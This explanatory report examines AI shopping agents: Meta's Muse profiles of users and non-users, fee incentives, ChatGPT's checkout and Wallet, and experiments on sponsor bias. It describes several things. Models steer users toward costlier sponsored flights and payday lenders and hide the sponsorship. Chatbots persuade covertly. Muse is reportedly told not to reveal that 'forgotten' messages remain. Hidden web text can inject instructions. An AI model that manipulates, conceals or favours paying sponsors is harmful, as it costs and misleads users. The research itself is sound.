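Muse keeps its knowledge of a user in text files on the VM. The fullest accounts of how it writes these files are based on its internal instructions, which users can open in Muse's file browser. Karan Joshi, an AI safety researcher, extracted the instructions and shared them with the magazine WIRED. Tech Times' *Meta's Muse AI Has a 'Page' for Everyone in Your Life* (2026) summarises WIRED's findings. TIME also reviewed instructions, and a Meta spokesperson did not dispute TIME's findings.

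Every hour, Muse updates its file on the user and a page for each person in the user's life, from partners and relatives to colleagues and people the user follows. It draws on whatever it has read, including chats with the user and the messages and emails it has permission to open. Each person's page starts nearly empty, and Muse fills it in under six headings: Facts, History, The relationship, In common, Open Threads and Strengthening.

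Some entries are mundane, such as where a friend lives, what they do for work and when their birthday is. Others are more intimate, such as how close two people are, what they have quarrelled about, what the relationship seems to need, and the "tensions and alliances" in the wider group. Muse also records open threads, such as a coming apartment move or a shared savings goal. Under Strengthening, it proposes conversation starters and ways to offer support. Its instructions are to rely on evidence and to treat an invented detail as worse than a blank.

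In its file on the user, Muse also tries to infer goals the user has never stated and notes which of its nudges get a response. TIME found an example about a user who "responds better to short nudges after 10 PM". The line comes from a prompt, so it may not describe a real person, but it illustrates the kind of pattern Meta wants Muse to notice. Each night, Muse analyses the day's conversations.

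The main weakness of purchase records is that they rarely contain reasons, and such a profile could help supply them. An order history might show that someone buys a present every June. Muse's page might also show that the present is for a sister who has just moved into a small flat and gone vegan, so an agent could avoid bulky or non-vegan gifts. A well-kept page could record some of the needs that models in Visa's test failed to ask about.

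It could also supply false ones. If a colleague jokes in an email about taking up golf, Muse may record golf as a hobby and suggest clubs for the leaving present. A wrong profile can be worse than none, as it was for Customer-R1. Meta's instruction not to invent facts addresses the problem, but Muse could follow it and still misread a real email. At launch, Meta gave examples of what memory lets Muse do, but no measurements of how often its pages are right or whether they lead to better purchases.

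Muse can use even a correct profile entry to help either the buyer or the seller. If a couple's profile records that they are saving for a deposit on a house, Muse can steer them away from an expensive sofa, but it could also use that fact to recommend paying for the sofa in instalments. In the earlier formula, a better profile improves the agent's estimate of v, the item's value to the user, but does not change λ, the weight on the operator's earnings.

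### People who never signed up

Muse writes pages about people who do not use it, based on what their friends and relatives have let it read. These non-users cannot opt out, according to *Meta Muse AI agent raises privacy fears for non-users* (Krištopaitytė, 2026). If each of the 4 million users had pages on 50 people, there would be 200 million pages, and many people would have more than one.

Meta says it does not share these files with other users' agents, so someone many users know would have many partial pages on separate machines rather than one combined file. The spokesperson told TIME that Muse remembers "information about others that you choose to share" so that it can be a helpful assistant. That fairly describes telling Muse that a guest is allergic to nuts, but it fits less well when a user connects an entire inbox, which includes years of other people's emails. The guest also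 can't see the page, so they can't correct it.

### Memory, shared lessons and training

Reports about Muse's data often run together three processes that have different controls.

| Process | What it uses | Where the result goes | The user's control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | Conversations and connected accounts | Files on the user's own VM | Read or export the files; tell Muse to forget something |
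| Shared lessons | Patterns from many users, without names | Meta, to improve Muse | Meta's launch statement mentions none |
| Model training | What users send to Meta's models | Future versions of the models | On by default; the user can opt out |

Muse stores its memory as notes on a private VM. When a task comes up, it reads the relevant notes along with the request, and the underlying model stays the same. According to eesel, data leaves the VM when the model has to process it, and also as telemetry (technical reports on how the system is running).

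Training changes the model itself. Axios reports that Meta can by default train its models on the queries people send, and that users can turn this off. The agent still updates its pages every hour after a user opts out, because the setting applies to training and not to memory. Deleting a page does not reverse any training already done.

Muse's instructions describe agents on many virtual machines (VMs) sharing lessons with one another after removing names and other identifying details. A lesson might be about when nudges are most persuasive. Meta's spokesperson told TIME that the company uses these lessons to improve the product overall and does not pass them directly from one VM to another.

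Removing names reduces the risk that a lesson exposes somebody, provided the lesson is general enough. "Short reminders work late in the evening" identifies no one, but a lesson about an unusual illness in a small town might identify the user who has it. An operator that wants to sell more doesn't need names, though. It can learn from a million anonymous users which wording gets people to buy, and each user's agent already has that user's profile.

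A user can tell Muse to forget something, but the message that contained it may stay in the chat. TIME found that Muse's instructions prohibit it from pointing this out or describing it as a failure to erase. A user who asks Muse to forget that they are in debt could easily assume that no record of it remains.

Meta plans a stronger option, Muse Confidential VM, which would encrypt the whole machine with a key that only the user holds, so that Meta could not read the contents. The company promised it for late 2026, and it was not yet available when TIME published in early October. The encryption would address much of the worry about who can read the pages, but less of the worry about which products the agent chooses, since Meta would still supply the model and write the instructions.

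### The plan to earn money

Muse launched with a free tier and subscriptions at $20 and $100 a month. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, told Axios that the free tier should be enough for the vast majority of users and that the subscriptions help pay for computing. Muse had no advertising, but Wang said the company was exploring ways to earn money from commerce.

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, was more specific on the company's earnings call of 21 October. According to Sunny K S in *Meta's Muse AI*, he said Meta would build shopping tools that earn a fee on transactions Muse helps bring about, and he expected businesses to pay it. Most people would use Muse for free, but they could subscribe for more advanced models or more usage, and businesses could subscribe for extra features. Meta usually builds a large audience before it tries to make money from a product, but Zuckerberg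 said it would move "somewhat sooner" this time because Muse costs so much to run and people were already using it to shop.

If the fee were 3%, a free user would have to buy about $667 of goods a month through Muse to bring in as much as a $20 subscriber. Few people shop that much through an agent, so a service that relies on fees has a strong reason to increase the number and size of purchases.

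The notes on nudges can help Meta earn more in fees. For example, if Muse suggested a $200 jacket to 4 million people and good timing raised the share who bought it from 10% to 15%, users would buy 200,000 more jackets. They would spend an extra $40 million, and Meta would earn an extra $1.2 million in fees. Meta would earn the same fee from buyers who were glad of the reminder as from those who would have been better off without the jacket.

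A percentage fee distorts some decisions more than others. If Muse bargains a $600 television down to $550, the user saves $50 and Meta loses $1.50, so Muse would prefer the higher price only if λ exceeded 33. Meta therefore has little reason to stop Muse from bargaining. The danger is greater when only one of two shops pays the fee. If that shop charges $600 for the television and the other charges $590, buying from the first costs the user an extra $10 and earns Meta $18. Muse would choose the shop that pays the fee once λ passed 0.56.

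Zuckerberg also described a network in which a user's agent talks to an agent that represents the business, instead of just visiting its website. If Meta provided both, it would be like an estate agent acting for both buyer and seller. Say a user would pay up to $80 for a lamp and the shop would accept as little as $50. Any price in between suits both, and whichever agent learns the other's limit can claim most of the $30 difference. The user would have to trust Meta to keep Muse's information about them from the shop's agent.

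### What the advertising promise covers

Meta promises that Muse does not share "a person's conversations or the data in their VM" with the company's ad systems. This covers the stored pages as well as the chats. If a user tells Muse about back pain, for example, Muse should not pass that on so that Instagram can show mattress ads.

Meta's promise does not cover transaction fees. A mattress company could pay Meta a share of each sale that Muse arranges, and Muse could use all the information it has about a user's back to arrange one. This would not break the promise, because no data would reach an advertising system.

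The promise as worded applies only to what Muse shares, but Meta can also learn about purchases from sellers. Many online shops report their sales to Meta to measure whether their ads worked. If Muse buys a mattress from such a shop, the shop may report the order, and the information could reach Meta's ad systems that way.

Meta's statement also describes only what Muse does now and doesn't commit Meta to continuing the practice. Wang's remark that there is no advertising in Muse described the product at launch. eesel quotes a commenter who was already asking how long it would take for the sentence about ad systems to disappear from Meta's site.

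### Whose agent is it?

The technology writer Azeem Azhar put the central question in the title of a September 2026 essay, *Your agent, whose interests?* One reason for concern is that the same company, Meta, runs the agent that interprets the user's wishes, chooses what the agent records about the user's habits, and expects to earn money from sellers when the user buys. Carissa Véliz, a philosopher at Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, told WIRED that people give AI systems far more information than they get back, and that the systems can infer still more, rightly or wrongly.

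Muse's manner may add to that advantage. Its instructions tell it to strengthen its relationship with the user by picking up inside jokes and memorable phrases, and they include the line "You are becoming someone." In voice mode, it must never refer to itself as "AI". People tend to question a friend's recommendation less than a shop assistant's, so they could trust an agent that seems like a friend even if a seller is paying its operator. Months of shared history will also make it harder for a user to switch to a rival.

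Meta responds that users stay in control. They decide how much access Muse gets, can disconnect services, and can see a record of everything it has done and plans to do. They can also export a copy of Muse's files, which makes leaving easier. David Singleton of Meta Superintelligence Labs, the company's AI division, wrote that Meta wants people to be able to see the notes Muse writes and explore how the system works.

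This openness is a check on Meta, and Joshi's discoveries depended on it. If Meta added an instruction for Muse to prefer shops that pay, someone would probably find it and publish it within days. But a preference that came from the model's training, or from the search service that supplies the products, would not appear in the files. TIME also doubts that most users know the files exist.

Meta also has commercial reasons for restraint. A subscriber who catches Muse overpaying can cancel, and a fee on completed sales depends on the user approving the purchase, while payment for ad views does not. These reasons are weak when users can't see the mistake, as with the $10 difference between the two televisions.

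The hourly pages, the shared lessons and the plan to charge businesses are documented, but the claim that Muse will favour businesses that pay is a prediction. TIME's investigation concerned the profile and reported no case of Muse steering a purchase towards a paying seller. If Meta introduces the fees, researchers could test the prediction directly by giving Muse the same shopping requests before and after a store starts to pay.

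## ChatGPT: from Instant Checkout to a wallet for agents

OpenAI began charging sellers for purchases made through its assistant about a year before Meta announced a similar plan for Muse. Its first service, Instant Checkout, let people buy products inside ChatGPT, but OpenAI pulled back from it within six months. In November 2026 it launched ChatGPT Wallet, which lets an agent pay at a store's own checkout once the user approves the basket. The user has firm control over payment but much less over which products the agent considers.

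### Buying inside the chat

Before Instant Checkout, ChatGPT could suggest products but sent shoppers to the seller's website to pay, much as a Google search does, according to Fortune's *OpenAI rolls out purchases direct from ChatGPT in a radical shift* (2025). Instant Checkout opened on 29 September 2025 to US users, including those on the free plan. They could buy from US sellers on the craft marketplace Etsy, and OpenAI said more than a million stores using Shopify's software would follow.

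When someone asked for a gift for a ceramics lover, for example, ChatGPT listed products from across the web, some with a "Buy" button. The user could tap it, confirm the address and payment details, and finish the order without leaving the conversation. Each order could contain only one item, though OpenAI planned to allow more.

ChatGPT sent the order to the store using the Agentic Commerce Protocol, a set of rules for exchanging orders between agents and stores. OpenAI developed it with the payments company Stripe and published it for anyone to use. The store accepted or declined each order, took the payment through its usual provider and shipped the goods. According to OpenAI's *Delegated Payment Spec*, ChatGPT supplied a payment authorisation that worked only once, and only for a particular store and amount. The store's name appeared on the customer's card statement, and the store handled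 refunds and disputed charges, according to OpenAI's *Agentic commerce in production*. OpenAI could therefore earn money from a sale without doing most of a retailer's work.

Sellers paid what OpenAI's *Buy it in ChatGPT* (2025) calls a "small fee" on each completed purchase. Mass Market Retailers' *OpenAI introduces 4% fee on e-commerce sales* puts the fee at 4% and cites a report that Amazon and TikTok charge sellers more. OpenAI said the fee did not affect users' prices or ChatGPT's product results. But stores set their own prices, so OpenAI could not guarantee that the fee left them unchanged.

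OpenAI said it did not prefer Instant Checkout items in its results, but it also listed "whether Instant Checkout is enabled" among the factors it used to rank stores selling the same product. The two statements are compatible if the first is about choosing products and the second is about choosing stores. Even so, OpenAI earned its fee only if the user bought from a store that had joined Instant Checkout.

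Ranking those stores higher could also have served the user, because a quick checkout saves effort. Suppose one store sells a mug for $50 with Instant Checkout and another sells it for $49 without. A loyal agent would rank the first store higher if the user valued the saved effort at more than $1. An agent that gave enough weight to OpenAI's $2 fee would do the same even for a user who didn't mind the effort, so no one could tell from the ranking alone whether the agent was serving the user or OpenAI.

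### Returning the checkout to the stores

OpenAI announced on 24 March, in *Powering Product Discovery in ChatGPT* (2026), that stores would use their own checkouts while it concentrated on helping people find products. It explained that the first version of Instant Checkout had not been flexible enough. MacRumors' *ChatGPT Revamps Shopping Features, Drops In-App Checkout* (2026) reports that the feature had apparently not caught on.

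Retailers had good reasons to want the checkout back. In *What It Means That The Leader In "Agentic Commerce" Just Pulled Back*, the research firm Forrester advised them to keep it, along with its data and profit margin. On its own site, a store can apply loyalty points, suggest a saucer to match a cup and see which items customers remove from their baskets. An order completed in ChatGPT offers few of those opportunities.

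OpenAI moved purchases into apps that retailers run inside ChatGPT, a spokesperson said in Retail Insight Network's *OpenAI shifts ChatGPT shopping plans to retailer-run apps*. Walmart's app takes shoppers from ChatGPT's suggestions to a Walmart environment with their account, loyalty benefits and Walmart's payment system. Shoppers buy from Shopify stores through the store's website, which opens in a browser inside ChatGPT. Shopify planned to switch on the ChatGPT channel by default for its merchants, according to Modern Retail's *Shopify says purchases are coming ‘inside ChatGPT’ through agentic storefronts* (2026). OpenAI's March announcement does not mention a fee on sales through either route.

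Google has a similar arrangement with Walmart. Google's own checkout lets people buy from participating retailers inside Gemini with a card saved in Google Pay, but Walmart's agent, Sparky, takes over the basket for Walmart items. An outside agent such as Gemini therefore influences which store the customer buys from, and the store then influences what else they buy. After a fairly neutral comparison of vacuum cleaners, a shopper may not notice that the next suggestion, a pack of spare filters, comes from the company selling them.

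OpenAI also redesigned its product search in March. Users can upload a photo to find similar items, narrow the results through conversation and compare products side by side. Retailers such as Target, Sephora and Best Buy supply product data through the Agentic Commerce Protocol, which OpenAI had built to carry orders. ChatGPT uses this data to recommend products, and stores can also send their promotions through the protocol.

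### A Wallet purchase, step by step

OpenAI returned to payments on 13 November 2026 with ChatGPT Wallet, built with American Express, Mastercard and Visa. It works through "dots", OpenAI's always-on personal agents. The first users were US adults who subscribed to ChatGPT's Pro plan and had an eligible US card.

Suppose a user asks a dot for a quiet cordless vacuum cleaner under $300. The purchase then goes as follows, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Wallet With Amex, Mastercard and Visa* (2026).

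1. The user adds a card to the wallet. This happens only once.
2. The dot finds a vacuum cleaner and prepares the order. The user reviews the items, the total and the selected card.
3. The user approves the purchase with a security check, such as Face ID or a fingerprint scan. This creates a record of what the user authorised.
4. The card network issues a payment token, a substitute for the real card with its own number, security code and expiry date.
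5. The store takes the payment with the token, and the charge goes to the user's real card. Neither the store nor the dot sees the real card details.
6. If the vacuum cleaner is defective, the user can return it under the store's policy or dispute the charge under the card's usual protections.

Inquisitr's *ChatGPT Wallet lets AI agents shop and pay for Pro users* (2026) reports that the token is valid for only one purchase. Muse's payment service creates a card number for each purchase, so the two companies protect the card in much the same way.

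Instant Checkout required stores to connect their systems to OpenAI's protocol before they could take orders from the chat. The wallet's token also removes this requirement, because it has an ordinary card number and expiry date. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026), businesses can accept the wallet with the systems they already have. The agent could then buy from far more stores, including some that have never dealt with OpenAI.

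Sellers can still refuse purchases by agents. United Airlines announced two days before the launch that it would block agents from booking tickets, and Delta and Amazon also ban purchases by agents. Other sellers may block agents by accident, because fraud-detection systems can mistake an agent for a criminal's software and decline or cancel a valid order. OpenAI is working with fraud-prevention companies to reduce these errors. It has also published guidance on letting ChatGPT's agents through a website's firewall (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be ‘safe and easy to use’*).

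By early December, OpenAI had begun extending the wallet to people on the cheaper Plus plan. Apetrei (2026) reports in *ChatGPT Wallet rolls out to more American Express cardholders* that they needed access to dots and a US consumer or small-business card issued by American Express. Luke Gebb, the head of innovation at American Express, had said the small start was deliberate and that OpenAI could "turn up the volume" when it chose.

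### What approval does and doesn't prevent

Requiring approval for each purchase is a strong defence against unauthorised spending. A dot cannot supply its user's fingerprint, so it cannot complete an order alone, even if hidden text on a web page tricks it into trying. If the text makes the dot add a second vacuum cleaner, the extra item and higher total should appear on the approval screen. A criminal who steals the token after the purchase gets a card number that no longer works.

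As with Muse, approval does much less to protect the user from a poor or slanted shortlist, since the user sees only the product that the dot picked. Card protections don't help here, because they cover problems such as a defective product, not a product that was merely second best. The record of approval helps the user if a store charges for the wrong item, but it could also count against them, because it shows that they agreed to buy this particular vacuum cleaner.

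Small losses of this kind can add up. If a dot makes 50 purchases a year and each leaves the user $5 worse off than the best available option, the user loses $250 a year even though every charge was authorised. The user could ask for a full comparison before each approval, but that would take up much of the time the agent was supposed to save.

### How ChatGPT chooses what to show

OpenAI explains its product rankings in general terms in *Shopping with ChatGPT Search*. ChatGPT shows products it judges relevant to the user's request, taking into account details such as price and reviews. It gives more weight to price if the user mentions a budget. Two people with the same budget can therefore see different products if only one of them mentions it.

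ChatGPT also uses its Memory feature, which carries information over from earlier conversations, and Custom instructions, which the user writes. In OpenAI's example, ChatGPT may leave clown outfits out of a search for dog costumes because the user once said they disliked clowns. OpenAI acknowledges that this could be a mistake, since the user might have liked a clown costume on a dog. The user can correct the error in the conversation, but only if they notice the omission.

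OpenAI's *Introducing shopping research in ChatGPT* describes a separate feature for longer searches that asks clarifying questions and draws on past conversations to write a buyer's guide. These questions could uncover the kind of needs that models often missed in Visa's test.

ChatGPT gets product information from stores, other data providers and the web. It also takes into account answers the model generates before it receives any new search results. This probably helps established brands, because the training data may include thousands of pages about them and none about a company that opened last month. Brands don't have to pay for this advantage, and OpenAI may not have intended it.

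Once the user selects a product, ChatGPT ranks the stores that sell it by factors such as availability, price, quality and whether the store is the maker or main seller. Instant Checkout is no longer among the listed factors. The first price ChatGPT shows usually comes from the top-ranked store and may not be the lowest. A cheaper offer may appear only after the user selects the product, sometimes with a "Best price" label. A label such as "Budget-friendly" may mean only that reviewers often mentioned good value.

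OpenAI's explanation covers product search in ChatGPT and does not mention dots. A dot that browses stores on its own may rank products differently, and its user would have less chance to see the alternatives.

### Advertising and fees

Businesses can now buy ads in ChatGPT themselves. An advertiser must set up a billing profile and a payment card in Ads Manager Beta before its campaign can start, according to OpenAI's *Billing & Payment*. OpenAI says ads are separate from product results. When it announced its first advertising tests in January 2026, it said ads would be labeled, would not influence ChatGPT's answers and would not appear for Plus or Pro subscribers. If that exclusion still applies, the people who can use the wallet see no ads in ChatGPT.

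OpenAI has published two versions of a help article about ChatGPT's product results. Both say the results are not ads, but only one adds that they are not "influenced by any OpenAI partnerships". Neither version has a date showing which is newer. The difference may just be an edit for length, but OpenAI's partners include stores that supply product data and run apps in ChatGPT, so a clear promise would be useful to shoppers.

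Outsiders cannot inspect the ranking system to check these statements, but researchers have tested what models do when an operator tells them to favour a sponsor. Agents could also put pressure on the advertising business, because someone who leaves the search for a vacuum cleaner to an agent may see none of the ads they might have seen while browsing. As agents do more of the shopping, operators have more reason to seek income from the purchases.

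For now, OpenAI takes no share of sales made through the wallet. Counting only sales fees, f in the earlier formula is zero for every item, so these fees give the dot no reason to favour one item over another. It is unclear from the launch reports whether the card networks or banks pay OpenAI anything. Such payments would not be unusual, since Apple collects a small fee from banks when people use Apple Pay.

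OpenAI charges no sales fee, but it has described this only as its initial policy, and a fee could bring in a lot of money. ChatGPT had nearly 100 million paying users by the end of September 2026. If each spent $100 a month through an agent and OpenAI charged stores the old 4%, it would earn about $400 million a month.

### Buying without asking each time

OpenAI expects users to eventually hand over purchases entirely. They would approve a spending limit, a category of goods or a period in advance, with extra safeguards such as biometric checks, and the agent would then buy without asking again. Visa mentioned both spending limits and required approvals when it announced its partnership with OpenAI, according to Schisgall's *Visa to Secure Payments for Shoppers on ChatGPT in OpenAI Partnership*. OpenAI has given no date for the change. Chaya Nayak, who leads its product work on monetisation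 and payments, told CNBC that the infrastructure would take time to build.

Limits set in advance make sense for routine purchases. Someone who orders the same coffee every month gains little from a fingerprint scan each time, and a firm monthly limit could help a person who tends to overspend.

But a spending limit doesn't ensure that the agent spends the money well. Suppose a user allows $150 a week for groceries, and the agent spends $140 on a basket that another store sells for $125. If this happens every week, the user overpays by $780 a year, though the agent never exceeds the limit. The user also loses the chance to reject a bad choice before paying, which would matter more if OpenAI brought back a sales fee. A monthly statement comparing each purchase with the best alternative the agent found would help the user spot some bad choices afterward, but it would omit any store the agent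 didn't search.

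## Experiments in which a model is told to favour a sponsor

Outsiders can rarely read the instructions a company gives its shopping agent, but researchers can write similar instructions and record how a model responds. An early study, *Ads that Talk Back* (2024), examined whether chatbots could carry advertising and found that working ads into answers lowered a model's scores on some benchmarks by roughly 2%. Experiments from 2026 measure what the sponsorship costs the user and whether the user notices it.

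### A cheap flight and a sponsored one

In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) had models act as the assistant on a flight-booking website. A customer wanted to fly from New York to Mumbai that day, and the researchers gave the model two economy flights with similar schedules. One cost $500 to $699. The other cost $1,200 to $1,500 and was on an airline that the instructions named as a sponsor.

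The instruction came in three versions. One asked the model to "prioritize displaying" the sponsors' flights, another to "try to guide customers towards purchasing" them, and the third said that company guidelines recommended favouring them. None ordered the model to recommend a sponsor. The wording made no significant difference to the results.

Of the 23 models, 18 recommended the expensive flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast recommended it in 83% of trials, Qwen3 Next in 70%, GPT-5.1 in 50%, Gemini 3 Pro in 37% and Claude 4.5 Opus in 28%. A customer who took the advice would have paid about $750 extra on average.

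The models also received a line about the customer's job. They recommended the sponsored flight 64.1% of the time to well-off customers, such as neurosurgeons and law-firm attorneys, and 48.6% of the time to lower-income customers, such as warehouse and fast-food workers. Letting the models reason before answering raised the rate for well-off customers by 17.5 percentage points. Income may not explain the whole gap, because most of the well-off customers were travelling for pleasure and most of the lower-income customers were dealing with an urgent problem.

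In real bookings, the cheapest flight isn't always the best one, and a richer traveller might gladly pay more for a better airline. The travel blog View from the Wing raises this objection in *ChatGPT, Grok And Other AI Travel Agents Picked $1,500 Sponsored Flights*. But Wu and colleagues drew the sponsors at random in each trial, so the better airline was as likely to be the cheap one as the expensive one, and the neurosurgeon's extra $750 didn't buy a better airline on average.

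Wu and colleagues also told the models how much money the customer had and what commission the website would earn. They then fitted a version of the logit model, in which the probability of recommending the sponsor is 1 / (1 + exp(-s)) and

s = α + β(c - C)/w + γrC

Here C is the price of the sponsored flight, c the price of the cheaper one, w the customer's wealth and r the commission rate. α measures the model's baseline tendency to favour the sponsor, β the weight it gives to the customer's money and γ the weight it gives to the commission. Most models had a strong baseline tendency to favour the sponsor and gave some weight to the customer's money, but they responded inconsistently to the commission.

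Maier, Sopa and colleagues repeated this test on GPT-3.5 Turbo in *Just Ask for a Table* (2026). Raising the commission from 1% to 20% changed the share of sponsored recommendations by at most 7 percentage points, while raising the customer's wealth from $500 to $200,000 changed it by about 80. In the earlier formula, v + λf, a bigger fee has a bigger effect. GPT-3.5 Turbo behaved more as if every sponsor had the same fixed bonus, so even a sponsor paying a tiny fee could distort its choices.

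### What the models left out

In a second test, the customer named the cheaper airline and asked to book it. Grok 4.1 Fast still brought up the sponsor's flight in every trial, and GPT-5.1 did in 88%. Wu and colleagues found no false statements about either flight. When models raised the sponsored flight, they hid its price in an average of 21% of cases and failed to disclose the sponsorship in 65%.

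Claude 4.5 Opus was among the models least inclined to recommend a sponsor, yet it failed to disclose the sponsorship in about 98% of the cases where it mentioned the sponsored flight. Most of the models did not disclose sponsorship when customers had not asked about it, even though the instructions did not tell them to hide it.

A third test involved payday lenders, which offer short loans at very high cost. Each model was told to promote two such lenders when it believed this was "necessary for the user's benefit". The users needed money for things such as rent, car repairs or a brother's insulin. Nine of the ten models suggested the lenders in at least 60% of trials. The tenth, Claude 4.5 Opus, did so in at most 1%.

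View from the Wing argues that the flight test mainly shows that models follow instructions, which is usually good. That explanation fits the payday test less well. A model that judged the loans harmful could have left them out and still followed its instruction, as Claude did, so the other models showed poor judgment.

Maier and colleagues found the same problem in 12 models, which promoted payday loans in 1,158 of 1,200 replies. They identified these replies by searching for the lenders' names and phrases such as "payday loan", which would also count warnings against such loans. They read 30 replies and estimated this error at below 2%, but 30 replies are too few to support that estimate.

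### How a user can override the sponsor

Ten of the 12 models in the replication were open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run them. They recommended the sponsored flight in 46.9% of trials on average, and individual models ranged from 17% to 81%. The other two, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, averaged 53%.

Maier and colleagues then tried adding one of four sentences to the customer's message. The most effective asked the model to list every flight in a neutral table and then pick the cheapest acceptable one. It cut the rate to 1% for the open-weight models and to zero for the other two. Telling the open-weight models to pick the cheapest acceptable flight, without a table, cut the rate to 2.4%. Despite the paper's title, most of the protection therefore seems to come from giving the model a clear rule. Asking the model to act as an independent travel adviser still left the rate at 20.1%.

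The website's owner had less success with a general instruction to be loyal to the customer. When Maier and colleagues added an instruction to act only in the customer's best interests, GPT-4o's rate of favouring the sponsor fell from 45% to 26%. In the original study, GPT-5.1 often recommended the sponsor more than 90% of the time even with such an instruction. An operator that sincerely asks its agent to be loyal to customers therefore still has to test whether the agent follows that instruction.

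The customer's rule worked because only price mattered and the model had both flights to compare. The rule would help less if the customer didn't know what to ask for or if the search had left out the better option.

The exact percentages depend on how researchers classify the replies. Maier and colleagues used GPT-4o to identify which flight each reply recommended, as Wu and colleagues had done for some of their tests. When two other models classified the same replies, the averages for open-weight models were 65% and 71%, compared with 47% using GPT-4o. With all three classifiers, the request for a table almost eliminated sponsored recommendations.

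### Whether people notice

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) tested people as well as models. They asked 2,012 frequent eBook readers in the United States to choose a book from a catalogue of 5,495 titles. A fifth of the books shown were sponsored, again chosen at random. Some participants used an ordinary search page, and the rest talked to a chatbot running one of five models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro.

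The table shows how often people chose a sponsored book and how well they detected the promotion. The detection score is the share of sponsored books among those a participant named as promoted. Anyone who noticed no promotion scored zero.

| How participants shopped | Chose a sponsored book | Average detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page with sponsored books at the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot showing sponsored books first, with neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
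| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

People choosing at random would have picked a sponsored book 20% of the time. Moving from a search page to a chat made little difference to how often people picked one, but telling the chatbot to persuade them made a very large difference. The results did not differ significantly between the five models. Only 22.3% of the people who talked to the openly persuasive chatbot reported any bias, although most of those who did could say which books it had favoured.

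The chatbots promoted the sponsored books partly by neglecting the others. They wrote 67 more words about a sponsored book than about an unsponsored one, and they often attached warnings to the unsponsored books or described them flatly. The warnings and flat descriptions predicted shoppers' choice of a sponsored book better than praise did. This is only a correlation, because the models chose their own tactics in each conversation. Outright false claims were rare, so a shopper who checked the facts about the sponsored book would usually have found nothing wrong.

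Participants could then keep their book or take $1 instead. Between 30% and 39% kept the book, with no significant difference between the groups, so the persuaded readers seemed to value their choices as much as anyone else. The sponsored books were chosen at random, so on average they were no worse than the others. The experiment shows how much a chatbot can control a choice, while the flight test gives a better idea of what a shopper could lose when the sponsored product is worse value.

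Learning about the promotion made people less likely to keep their books. After the researchers explained the experiment, the share who kept their book fell by about 5 percentage points in the three persuasion groups, or roughly one in seven of those who had kept it. In the search group it fell by 1.2 points, which could be due to chance. People had rated the chats as more satisfying than the search page, so an operator caught steering them could lose some goodwill.

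The labels and warning lowered sponsored choices by 5.7 points, which was not statistically significant. Salvi and colleagues designed their study to detect differences of about 10 points, so they could easily have missed a modest benefit. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) found that disclosing a chatbot's intent to persuade reduced its influence, and 79.1% of people who saw the disclosure remembered it afterwards. Disclosure probably helps somewhat, but more than half of the readers shown the warning and labels still chose a sponsored book.

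Letting an agent make the decision may reduce the harm from a manipulative assistant but not eliminate it. *The Illusion of Choice* tested an assistant that drew on planted false sources and had hidden instructions to present the evidence misleadingly. The manipulation lowered the accuracy of people's decisions by up to 50 percentage points, and the accuracy of decisions agents made on someone's behalf by up to 28.

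### A hidden instruction or a trained-in bias

A chatbot reads the operator's instructions, known as the system prompt, before it reads the user's message. Developers train models to give the system prompt priority when the two conflict. Otherwise, any user could persuade a bank's chatbot to ignore its security rules. But the same priority lets an operator tell the model to favour a sponsor, and the user sees only the answer.

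GPT-4o's rate of sponsored recommendations ranged from 45% down to zero depending on the sentences added to these texts, although the model itself did not change. Whether a model acts in its user's interest can therefore depend on a few sentences, which an operator could change as soon as a sponsor signs a contract.

An instruction to favour a sponsor need not mention products. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) examines how an agent could steer a purchase through the questions it asks. For example, if an agent asks a television buyer about picture quality but never about price, the buyer's answers will point towards an expensive set.

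An operator could also train the model to favour a sponsor by rewarding it for choosing that sponsor. Another possible method is activation steering, which changes the model's internal activity while it runs, for instance by strengthening the pattern that represents a brand. Wu and colleagues mention both methods but tested only written instructions.

Some biases arise without a sponsor. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* reports that models' hidden preferences for certain sources influence the information they pass on. An agent that gives more weight to one review site than another could favour the brands rated highly there, even if nobody intended it.

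A trained-in bias is harder to find because it would not appear in the system prompt. Researchers would have to test the agent's choices, for example by repeatedly swapping the brand names on two otherwise identical products and checking whether its choice changes with them. The bias is also harder to remove, since the operator must retrain the model instead of deleting a line from the prompt. Training is therefore a poor way to serve advertisers, whose contracts may last only weeks, but it would better suit a company that wants its agent to prefer the company's own products for years.

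### Advertisements written for agents

A sponsor can also pay a publisher, rather than the agent's operator, to place ads in text that an agent reads. In July 2026, TIME began putting ads in text-only copies of its pages meant for AI systems, according to Digiday's *Time has started serving ads to AI agents*. Ally Bank and the Project Management Institute were among the first buyers.

Lane (2026), in *How Time Serves Ads to AI Agents*, requested the same pages while posing as different visitors. A person's browser received the normal article. Agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Perplexity received a text-only copy, and about a quarter of those copies contained an advertisement between the headline and the article. The advertisement made up 41% to 70% of the page's data. The one for Ally, a bank, consisted of questions and answers, such as "What online banks have no ATM fees?", and each answer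 named Ally first.

A label at the top identifies the block as sponsored content, but many AI systems cut long pages into pieces and retrieve only the piece that seems to answer a question. Lane points out that a piece from the middle of the advertisement would have no label and would appear to come from TIME. An agent looking for a bank account could repeat the bank's claims as TIME's findings. Even a loyal agent could do this, because the advertisement distorts its estimate of what the account is worth to the user.

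TIME also serves the advertisements to programs that collect text for training models. A model trained on those pages could learn a paid claim, and there would be no instruction to reveal where the claim came from.

Nobody has shown that these advertisements work. Digiday reports that it is unclear whether models treat them differently from articles. TIME's advertising partner, Mobian, asks AI search engines the questions from each advertisement and tracks how the brand fares over time. Text-only pages may not attract extra attention. An analysis of 1.6 million citations in AI answers found that such pages were no more likely to be cited, according to Digiday's *The case for and against markdown for AI bots*.

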